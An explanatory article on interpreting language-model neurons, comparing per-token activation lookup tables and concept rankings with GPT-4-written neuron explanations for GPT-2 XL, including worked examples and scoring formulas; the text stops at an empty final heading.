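# Explaining neurons by the tokens that activate them, compared with explanations written by a language model

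## What it means to explain a neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers design the training process, but nobody writes the computation the model learns, which is stored as a very large collection of undocumented numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. One common approach studies the network's neurons, small units that each output a single number, and describes the text that makes each one active, such as "years" or "French words". A researcher can get such a description with relatively little computation by running a lot of text through the model and counting which words occur with high activity. A researcher can also show samples of the text and the neuron's activity to a second language model and have it write a one-sentence description, but this takes more computation.

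Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used the more expensive method, explanations written by a language model, at scale. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 of GPT-2 XL's neurons with an announcement of the same title. GPT-2 XL is small and old by present standards, but much of the later argument about neuron explanations goes back to this set of explanations.

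### Tokens, layers and neurons

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The model card for Microsoft's *gpt2 large*, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-2 XL, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens. The splits can fall in odd places. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard" (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

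A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream at every token position. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward component, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The two take turns adding to the residual stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of the model's parameters.

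The neurons in question sit in the MLP. Each has a list of input weights *k*, a constant *b* and a list of output weights *v*. If *x* is the list of numbers that arrives at a given token, the neuron computes

*a* = σ(*k* · *x* + *b*)

where *k* · *x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ is a fixed curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to about zero. The number *a* is the neuron's activation at that token. When it is above zero, the neuron fires. The neuron then adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream, and the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. So the input weights settle when a neuron fires and the output weights settle what its firing does.

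Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the input weights act as keys, which match patterns in the text, and the output weights act as values, which make certain next tokens more likely. The patterns tended to be shallow in lower layers and more about meaning in upper ones. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which still divides each neuron into an input side and an output side. Each neuron has two lists of input weights and multiplies their results, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

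GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, according to LabIndex's *GPT-2* entry. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). At that ratio, GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in all.

Although an MLP processes one position at a time, its neurons can depend on context, because attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a one-billion-parameter model that fires on the token "return" only if the surrounding text is code in the programming language Go. A description of this neuron that mentions only the token is incomplete.

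### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which undermines the hope of explaining each neuron by one thing. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that detect two-word expressions such as "prime factors", where the pair means something different from its parts. On their test data, they found many neurons that separated the expression almost perfectly from near misses. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a great variety of unrelated word sequences. One of them, in a model with 70 million parameters, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations would not have revealed this, because 16 of the top 20 examples from ten billion tokens were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

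Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by superposition, in which a network represents more features of the text than it has neurons. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion different pairs of tokens, and one layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons. Even if only a small fraction of the pairs matter, the layer has too few neurons to use a separate one for each. The same neuron can help represent many pairs with little interference because only one pair can end at any given position, and a combination of neurons can identify a pair precisely even when no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found three polysemantic neurons that all respond to "social security". The sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. *Toy Models of Superposition (2022)*, a study of small artificial networks, reports that the MLP neurons in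 early transformer layers are extremely polysemantic, which is consistent with this explanation. A single short phrase therefore can't describe everything a polysemantic neuron responds to.

One response is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that re-expresses a model's activations through a much larger set of units, then reconstructs the activations from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while allowing only a few units to be active at a time. Each unit, called an SAE latent, outputs one number per token, as a neuron does, so the same methods can explain it. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing. However, the reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a case where researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with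 16 million latents, and the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computation. On current measures, latents are also not much clearer than neurons. Ye and colleagues compared SAE latents with ordinary MLP neurons on a standard set of benchmarks and found scores in a similar range, with latents slightly better in some respects and neurons slightly better in others.

### An explanation as a prediction

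Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis and judging it by whether it makes good predictions. A phrase such as "years between 2000 and 2003" is hard to prove wrong if it is read only as a label. Descriptions need testing because people have assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction in a model's activations, depending on which body of text the examples came from.

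Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out what the prediction is. A language model deals only in strings of text, so they took the meaning of an explanation *E* to be a set of strings, its denotation, written ⟦*E*⟧. For "years between 2000 and 2003" the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". It also contains "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other ways of naming the same years. Let *Q* be a collection of test strings and *a*(*q*) the neuron's activation on the string *q*. The explanation is then correct for that neuron on *Q* if, for every *q* in *Q*,

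*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* is in ⟦*E*⟧.

An explanation is correct if the neuron fires on every string the explanation picks out and on no others. Nobody can test an infinite set of strings, so the experimenter uses a finite sample, such as four years, including "2001", that the explanation picks out, plus "pizza" and "$5.75", which it doesn't. Huang and colleagues count a Type I error if the neuron doesn't fire on "2001", and a Type II error if it fires on "pizza".

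Both halves of the condition matter. If an explanation says that a neuron responds to "any text at all", its denotation includes every string on which the neuron fires, so a test confined to those strings would give this useless explanation full marks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations (2025)* brings 19 existing evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and finds that most commonly used metrics, including those that score an explanation only on highly activating inputs, fail at least one of two simple sanity tests.

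The definition is arguably too demanding. It counts a barely positive activation on a stray token as firing, just as it does a very strong one, while some other tests compare the predicted strength of activity instead. It also depends on readers being able to agree on what is in ⟦*E*⟧. Huang and colleagues had to stipulate that "between 2000 and 2003" includes both end points. They quote a GPT-4 explanation that reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it covers the question mark. More than 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to", which leave unclear how close the relation must be. Part of an explanation's error rate may therefore come from its wording rather than a mistaken idea of the neuron.

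### Encoding a concept and using it

If a neuron fires on exactly the right years, its activity tracks the concept, and researchers say that the neuron encodes it. But the model may not use the neuron when it produces a year. If it does, changing the neuron's activation should change the output in the way the concept implies. For example, a model completing "The year after 2001 is" should produce a different year, not nonsense.

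An explanation can accurately describe when a neuron fires even if the neuron has little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that are active on French text and almost silent on other languages, so the explanations describe when they fire about as well as neuron explanations can. They then fixed a single such neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French. The prediction error rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. Other neurons in the larger model may carry the same information and make up for the loss, in which case the neuron has a role that this test cannot detect. Either way, editing that neuron would do very little to change how the larger model handles French.

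A model can also represent information that is of no use for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* describes models trained on tasks that a particular linguistic property did not help to solve. The property could still be predicted from the models' internal representations more accurately than by always guessing the most common label.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) applied the distinction to ranking neurons. They studied the multilingual model M-BERT and defined a neuron as one of the 768 numbers in its representation of a word. They used three methods to rank these neurons by relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. Two of the methods trained a classifier to predict the attribute. The third took the difference between a neuron's average value on words with one label and its average value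 on words with another.

The simple method, which ranks neurons only by their average activity, usually came last when the task was to read the attribute off the top-ranked neurons, but it usually came first when Antverg and Belinkov altered those neurons and watched the model's output. For Spanish gender in an early layer, altering the method's top 50 neurons gave the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. The classifier that had been best at picking small sets of informative neurons reached 25%, with 80 neurons altered. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same. Their result also means that ranking neurons by average activity can be a good guide to what a model uses.

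The neuron whose activation is most informative about the input is not always the one that most affects the output. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five recent models copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. Their "neurons" are single dimensions in the output of an attention component. They ranked these neurons by how much the activation reveals about whether the prompt calls for such a lookup, and again by how much the probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, as may also be the case with French.

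### What a baseline is for

A score for an explanation means little without a baseline. Ye and colleagues measured how accurately a simple classifier can recognise properties of a text from a layer's units. In the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents scored 0.846 and ordinary neurons 0.827. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so most of the score did not depend on anything learned in training.

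A baseline supplies this kind of comparison. Randomly chosen neurons, or explanations assigned to neurons at random, provide the lowest baseline. For written explanations, a more interesting baseline is a table of how active each neuron is on each token, which a researcher can compile by running text through the model once. A written explanation needs the same data, plus at least one call to a large language model per neuron and further calls to check the result. It should therefore predict something that the table does not. This is possible because a table of single tokens cannot describe a neuron that fires only on "return" in Go code. In the project by Bills and colleagues, one team member compared neurons with token baselines and found some with less obvious behaviour, including neurons that respond to similes.

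The question is whether we learn more about when a neuron fires, and what its model uses it for, from a sentence written by a language model than from a count of the tokens that activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues addressed the second part, what the model uses a neuron for, in 2023. In GPT-2 XL, neurons chosen by their activity on the relevant tokens affected the output far more than neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by those explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

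## How token-based baselines are built

Both token-based baselines use each neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary, measured by running text through the model. For GPT-2 XL, this makes a grid of about 15.4 billion averages, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. A neuron's row is its token lookup table, which researchers use to predict when the neuron fires. To find the neurons that go with a concept, such as numbers or days of the week, researchers compare the columns of the tokens that express the concept with the other columns, and sort the neurons by the result. This sorted list is the token-activation correlation baseline. Unlike the lookup table, it requires someone to choose a concept and its tokens beforehand.

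### The token lookup table

Suppose that the token *t* occurs *n* times in a body of text, and that the neuron's activations at those places are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. The table's entry for *t* is their average:

*T*(*t*) = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

On new text, the prediction for each token is its entry in the table, regardless of the surrounding words. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-4's explanations with a table of such averages. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to SAE latents.

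In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) stored the highest activation they had observed on each token and predicted 0 for tokens they had not observed. A table of these maxima misses few of a neuron's activations, but it predicts many that do not happen, because one strong activation in an unusual context sets the prediction for that token in every context.

The average is a demanding baseline. Of all the rules that look only at the current token, it has the smallest squared error and the highest correlation with the real activations, at least on the text behind the table. That highest correlation is

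*r*max = (standard deviation of *T*) / (standard deviation of *a*),

where both standard deviations run over all the tokens in the text. The reason is that a rule of this kind gives one answer for every occurrence of "Wednesday", so it cannot follow the ups and downs of the activation from one "Wednesday" to the next. It can only match the differences between one token's average and another's, and the table already contains those. With enough data, then, a written explanation that mentions only the current token can equal the table but not beat it. To do better, it has to include something about the context.

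### A neuron that fires on "on Wednesday"

Huang and colleagues describe a neuron in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 explained as "days of the week". The explanation failed on sentences where the day did not follow the word "on". The neuron also fired consistently for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", which the explanation does not mention.

A simplified version of this neuron, with made-up numbers, shows how a table and a sentence can fail in the same way. Suppose that its activation is 6 on a day name after "on" and 0 on everything else, and that half of the day names in the text behind the table follow "on". Every day name then has the entry 3, and all other words have 0. Eight tokens from new text might look like this:

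| Token | Activation | Lookup table | "Days of the week" | "Days of the week after 'on'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wednesday" in "on Wednesday" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Friday" in "on Friday" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday" | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Friday" in "last Friday" | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Four other words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with activation** | | **0.58** | **0.58** | **1** |

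The activations and the table's predictions both average 1.5. Multiplying each token's two deviations from 1.5 and adding up the products gives 18. The squared deviations add up to 54 for the activations and 18 for the predictions, so the correlation is 18 / √(54 × 18) = 0.58. No rule that uses only the current token can achieve a higher correlation, since 0.58 is the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation (1.5) to the activations' (2.6).

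The explanation "days of the week" picks out the same four tokens as the table. Correlation ignores scale, so both score 0.58 even though one predicts 1 and the other 3. Adding "after 'on'" to the explanation raises its score to 1.

The real neuron also responds to unrelated tokens. If one of the four other words is "Facebook" after "on", with an activation of 6, the score for "days of the week after 'on'" drops to 0.75 and the score for "days of the week" to 0.26. The table scores 0.60 if "Facebook" also followed "on" half the time in the text used to build it, which gives "Facebook" an entry of 3. A table includes unrelated tokens automatically, while a written explanation includes them only if its writer notices them.

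EleutherAI, an AI research group, discusses a similar case, an SAE latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers most of the places where the latent fires, but low precision because "stop" often occurs where the latent is silent. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall. A token table has the first explanation's low precision whenever a unit depends on context.

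### Ranking neurons for a concept

For their causal comparison, Huang and colleagues needed a list of the neurons most closely tied to a concept. They gave the highest ranks to neurons with high activation on tokens that express the concept and low activation on the other tokens in the test inputs, then took the top *K* percent. They describe this ranking only in words, and several formulas fit the description.

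Let *m*₁ be a neuron's average activation on the concept's tokens and *m*₀ its average on all other tokens. The simplest score is the difference of means:

*D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Another option is to label each token 1 if it expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and to correlate the labels with the activations. If *s* is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation and *p* is the share of tokens with the label 1, the correlation works out as

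*r* = (*D* / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Since *p* is the same for every neuron, this sorts neurons by *D*/*s*, the difference of means relative to how much the neuron varies overall.

A researcher can also use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible activation cut-off, the curve plots the share of the concept's tokens above it against the share of other tokens above it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen concept token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting as half.

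Some published scores are versions of these. Ma and colleagues rank latents by Cohen's *d*, which is *D* divided by the spread within the two groups. On the same data, this always gives the same order as *r*. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measure the fraction of a neuron's variance that the label explains, which is *r* squared.

The difference of means, the correlation and the AUC can disagree completely. For example, a sample of 1,000 tokens might include ten day names, and three neurons might respond to them differently. The "on Wednesday" neuron has an activation of 6 on five of the day names and 0 elsewhere. A broad neuron has an activation of 2 on all ten day names and on ten unrelated tokens, and 0 elsewhere. A faint neuron has an activation of 1 on all ten day names and 0 elsewhere.

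| Neuron | Difference of means | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On Wednesday" | 3.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Broad | 1.98 | 0.70 | 0.995 |
| Faint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Difference of means ranks the "on Wednesday" neuron first and the faint one last. Correlation and AUC both rank the faint neuron first, but they order the other two differently. Half of the broad neuron's firings have nothing to do with days, but this barely lowers its AUC because those ten false alarms are a small fraction of the 990 other tokens. With only 40 other tokens, its AUC would be 0.88.

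*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports the same weakness when these formulas score explanations. AUC often failed to detect explanations that were too broad, and the difference of means often failed to detect ones that were too narrow. Correlation detected both errors. The failures came mainly from rare concepts, and most metrics could distinguish a correct concept from an overly broad one if it applied to more than a tenth of the inputs. Concepts are not rare in Huang and colleagues' prompts. In "The capital of Canada is", for example, one word in five names a location. The choice of formula therefore probably mattered less for these prompts than it would for ordinary text.

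Correlation is the best of the three for finding neurons that detect a concept and little else, but it is less clearly the best for choosing neurons to alter. The faint neuron detects day names perfectly, but swapping its value between a day name and another word changes it by only 1, compared with 6 for the "on Wednesday" neuron when it fires. The difference of means reflects the size of these changes. The simple ranking that did well when Antverg and Belinkov altered M-BERT's neurons also used this kind of score. None of the three formulas accounts for a neuron's output weights, which also determine how much a swap matters.

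### Choices that change the result

A table entry averages over all the contexts in which a token occurs, so it depends on the text used. The entry for "Wednesday" would be close to 6 in news reports, which are full of phrases like "on Wednesday", but might be close to 0 in a collection of timetables. Some neurons may also respond to things that the text does not contain. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of models from Meta. In some layers of the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The tables for these neurons contain only zeros, although Voita and colleagues note that the neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text.

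A table should be tested on different text from the text used to build it. If a token occurs only once, its entry is its own activation, so a test on the same text would count it as a perfect prediction. Foote and colleagues avoided this by taking the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, building the table from ten of them and testing it on the other ten. However, this doesn't show how well the table predicts activations on ordinary text, where the neuron is mostly inactive. Huang and colleagues' ranking uses activations on the test inputs, the same prompts in which they then alter the neurons. GPT-4 wrote its explanations without seeing those prompts, so the ranking had an advantage.

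Any table of per-token averages handles rare tokens poorly. An average over one or two occurrences is unreliable, and a token that never occurred has no average. A written explanation can do better, because "days of the week" covers "Thursday" even if the text it was based on included only the other six days.

The table also lacks entries for words that are split into several tokens. It has entries for "mag" and "enta", for example, but none for "magenta". When a string has several tokens, Huang and colleagues use the highest activation among them, which gives longer strings more chances to count as firing. A common word can also have several versions, each with its own token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "on" has four in GPT-2, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. They found groups of neurons that respond to the same word but differ in how they respond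 to its versions. Merging the versions into one entry would hide these differences, while keeping them separate leaves less data for each.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted the SAE latents in GPT-2 Small that respond to a single token. They looked at the 20 highest activations of each latent. The second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest, and at least 60% of the 20 had to fall on the same word, ignoring capitals. They found 4,227 latents that met both criteria. Also requiring the token to begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words, reduced the count to 364.

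Many evaluations also classify each activation as firing or not firing, and researchers use different thresholds. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, while Foote and colleagues require half of the neuron's highest activation in the training data. With a threshold of zero, the table for the simplified "on Wednesday" neuron predicts firing on all four day names, which gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. If a few more day names without "on" lower the entries from 3 to 2.9, and the threshold is half the maximum, the table predicts no firing anywhere and its recall is zero. The correlation is 0.58 in both cases.

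A threshold that suits one set of units can also fail on another. Using their criteria, Cho and colleagues found almost no single-token latents in LlamaScope, a family of SAEs, because a conversion step had changed how its activations are distributed. A different method, which compares a latent's weights with the model's vectors for individual tokens, found 2,872 single-token latents in one model. In a test on ordinary text, each of them fired on its expected token at least once.

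### From single tokens to short sequences

A table of token pairs would perfectly predict the activations of the simplified "on Wednesday" neuron, with an entry of 6 for "on Wednesday" and 0 for "every Wednesday". But most of GPT-2's 2.5 billion possible pairs never occur, even in a large body of text. Longer sequences, or *n*-grams, make this problem worse, since a sequence of six tokens is unlikely to occur twice.

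Foote and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small model with six layers of 3,072 neurons. They compared a table of single tokens with a table that looks up each token together with the five before it. They also developed a method of their own, Neuron to Graph, which works out how much context each neuron needs:

1. In each passage, it finds the token with the highest activation, and adds preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of its value in the full passage.
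2. It replaces each remaining token with a blank and checks how far the activation falls, which shows which of them matter.
3. A second language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the tokens that matter. The method keeps those that still produce at least half the activation.
4. It joins the resulting sequences into a graph. Tokens that don't matter become wildcards, and a new text receives a prediction if it matches a path through the graph.

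The results below are averages over the neurons of a layer. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token plus five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
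| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The table of long sequences is nearly always right when it predicts a firing in the first layer, but it misses 87% of the firings. The single-token table misses fewer firings, but its predictions are wrong more often. Choosing the context separately for each neuron works better than either table and needs no written explanation. Building the graphs for the whole model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor. But the model was a favourable case, because its designers chose an activation function that encourages each neuron to respond to one thing.

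Voita and colleagues used *n*-grams to find neurons that a short list could describe completely. They called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of up to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. The "on Wednesday" neuron fails the first condition because it does not fire on half of the day names. The largest OPT model had 5,351 token detectors, and the tokens on each neuron's list were mostly variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Results for pairs and triples were similar, but the gap between small and large models was even larger.

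More recently, Ma and colleagues used such lists to test a more ambitious explanation, that some SAE latents represent reasoning. Earlier researchers had interpreted latents this way because they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues selected latents in the same way and listed the tokens, pairs and triples with the highest average activation for each, including only pairs that occurred at least three times and triples that occurred at least twice. When they inserted a few of these into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the latents became active, depending on the model, layer and data. A short list of tokens explains when these latents fire better than the label "reasoning" does.

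No list of token sequences can explain some units. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 can each be activated by a single token, but that a minority respond to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that fires when a sequence of tokens repeats, whatever the tokens are. Voita and colleagues found neurons that depend on position and ignore the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover the positions, each firing in its own set of ranges. A sentence can describe a rule about repetition or position in a few words, but a table would need an entry for every sequence that fits the rule.

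### Why early layers depend more on the current token

A neuron in the first layer receives the sum of three things: a vector *e* that stands for the current token, a vector *p* for its position, and whatever attention has brought in from earlier tokens, *c*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its activation is

*a* = σ(*k* · *e* + *k* · *p* + *k* · *c* + *b*)

A lookup table can capture the effect of *k* · *e* because this term is the same every time the token occurs, whereas *k* · *c* changes with the text. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the output of all earlier attention and MLP components, much of which depends on other tokens. The part that depends only on the current token therefore tends to shrink with depth.

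Consistent with this account, the F1 scores of Foote and colleagues' single-token table fall by half between the first layer and the sixth. When they gradually removed earlier tokens from a passage, neurons in later layers needed more text to stay active. In GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for a single word or word piece sit mostly in the first two layers. Neurons that respond to the previous token, such as one that fires if that token contains a comma, are most common in layers 4 to 6. A table of token pairs describes these neurons well, but a table of current tokens captures almost nothing about them. Among the single-token latents that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, 91% were in layer 0, where attention has not yet mixed in information from other positions.

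A unit can respond to one token without the model having learned anything, because the token's vector is in the residual stream from the start. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) measures how widely a latent's strongest activations are spread over different tokens. SAEs on models with random weights also yielded latents that respond to a single token, and these were easy to explain. Only models trained on real text yielded more complex latents that still matched their explanations. A table that predicts a unit well is not, by itself, evidence that the unit does anything sophisticated.

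Layer depth is only a rough guide to how much a model's activations depend on single tokens. In large OPT models, Voita and colleagues found token detectors throughout the first half of the network, and each layer's detectors covered mostly different tokens from those in earlier layers. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that even in later layers, the residual stream at a given position often remains close to what the model produces when given only that position's token.

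Even in the first layer, some neurons respond to the surrounding text as well as the current token. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Small. Some of the first layer's attention components average broadly over the preceding text, so a neuron can pick up the general character of a passage. Gibson held the current token fixed at "the" and calculated how much each possible earlier token would raise or lower a neuron's activation. One neuron distinguishes British from American English. Words like "colour" and "centre" push its activation in one direction, and "color" and "center" push it in the other. A lookup table misses this distinction because its single entry for "the" averages the two cases.

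## How a language model writes and scores an explanation

Bills and colleagues' method uses language models in three roles. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contains the neuron. The explainer, GPT-4, receives text marked with the neuron's activations and writes a sentence about what the neuron responds to. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives that sentence and some new text, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The explanation's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations.

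### Writing the sentence

The researchers ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. To explain a neuron, they used the excerpts with its highest activations, because these led to better explanations than random excerpts did. Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 used for each explanation, but *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five used. Five is more plausible for a single prompt, because the prompt needs about four tokens for every token of text and had to fit into about 4,100 tokens. Twenty 64-token excerpts would take up more than 5,000.

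The prompt puts each token on its own line, followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. To get this number, the software divides the activation by the highest one in the neuron's excerpts, multiplies by ten and rounds down. Negative activations become 0. The lines below come from an example at the start of the prompt, which shows GPT-4 what to do:

```
the        0
sense      0
of         0
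together   3
ness       7
in         0
our        0
town       1
is         0
strong     0
.          0
```

The explanation for this example is "phrases related to community". Two more examples follow the same pattern, with the explanations "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'" and "words related to physical medical conditions". GPT-4 then receives the excerpts for the new neuron and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for", in at most 60 tokens by default. The instructions specify a single sentence and include "Don't list examples of words", which steers GPT-4 away from the kind of information in a token lookup table.

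Two of the three sample explanations contain "related to", which may be one reason the phrase is so common in the explanations for GPT-2 XL. Newer models also produce the phrase when given the prompt. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the units inside language models, has an adapted version of the prompt called *oai_token-act-pair*. With GPT-4 Turbo, this version produced "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises".

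Lee and colleagues tested whether the explainer needs every token's exact activation. Their simplest alternative, called Summary, shows the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it was 0.121 for the original prompt and 0.124 for Summary, not a significant difference. GPT-4 apparently made little use of the exact activations beyond identifying which tokens had high ones.

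A more serious limitation is the choice of excerpts. For the "on Wednesday" neuron, the strongest excerpts all contain a day name after "on". They don't show whether the neuron would also fire on "every Wednesday", so "days of the week" is a reasonable guess. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revised the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. A sentence with "every Wednesday" would be a useful counterexample here.

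### Predicting activations from the sentence

The simulator's prompt has a similar format, but the explanation comes first and the activations are missing. The instructions say that most activations will be 0. Bills and colleagues used a shortcut to get the predicted activations in one pass over the text, because having the model write a number after each token is slow.

In the shortcut, the word "unknown" replaces every activation. As a language model reads a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, even where the prompt already contains the next word. The researchers read off the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to 10 just before each "unknown". This works because each example at the start of the prompt begins with a run of "unknown" and then switches to real numbers, so the model always treats a real number as a possible next word.

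If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the number *i*, the simulated activation is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

*s* = (0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + … + 10 × *p*₁₀) / (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₀)

For example, the simulator might assign a probability of 0.6 to 0, 0.1 to 5 and 0.2 to 8, with the remaining 0.1 going to words that are not numbers. The simulated activation is the average over the numbers, (0.5 + 1.6) / 0.9, or about 2.3. A value like this can mean that the neuron probably fires weakly, or that it probably doesn't fire at all but may fire strongly.

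The shortcut needs the simulator's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Lee and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the simulator. A slower version, which uses a separate prompt for each token and ends the text at that token, also needs the probabilities.

### The simulation score

The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated activations *s*, taken over all the tokens in the test excerpts:

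score = covariance of *a* and *s* / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *s*)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Because the score is a correlation, it doesn't depend on scale, so the simulator's range of 0 to 10 doesn't have to match the neuron's own units.

The score depends heavily on the test excerpts. Random text would show how well the explanation works in ordinary use, but most neurons fire rarely. Suppose that a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, independently of its other firings. The chance that it fires at least once in ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each is about 6%. If it never fires, the standard deviation of *a* is zero and the correlation is undefined. If it fires once, the whole score depends on that one token. For a reliable score, the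 simulator would have to process many thousands of tokens for each neuron.

Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. The strong excerpts ensure that there is activity to predict, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation that predicts activity everywhere. This mixture also suits polysemantic neurons, whose behaviour one short sentence may not fully cover, because an explanation can still score well by describing what the neuron responds to most strongly. However, the score is then less informative about the neuron's weaker activations. OpenAI describes explanations that score at least 0.8 as accounting for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, according to GPT-4.

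An explanation could score highly because GPT-4 can use it, even if people cannot understand it. To check for this, Bills and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements and found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, as Atkinson and Feucht report. Bills and colleagues also proposed an ablation score, which measures how the subject model's output changes when simulated activations replace real ones, but they mostly used the correlation score, which takes less compute.

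### The scores for GPT-2 XL

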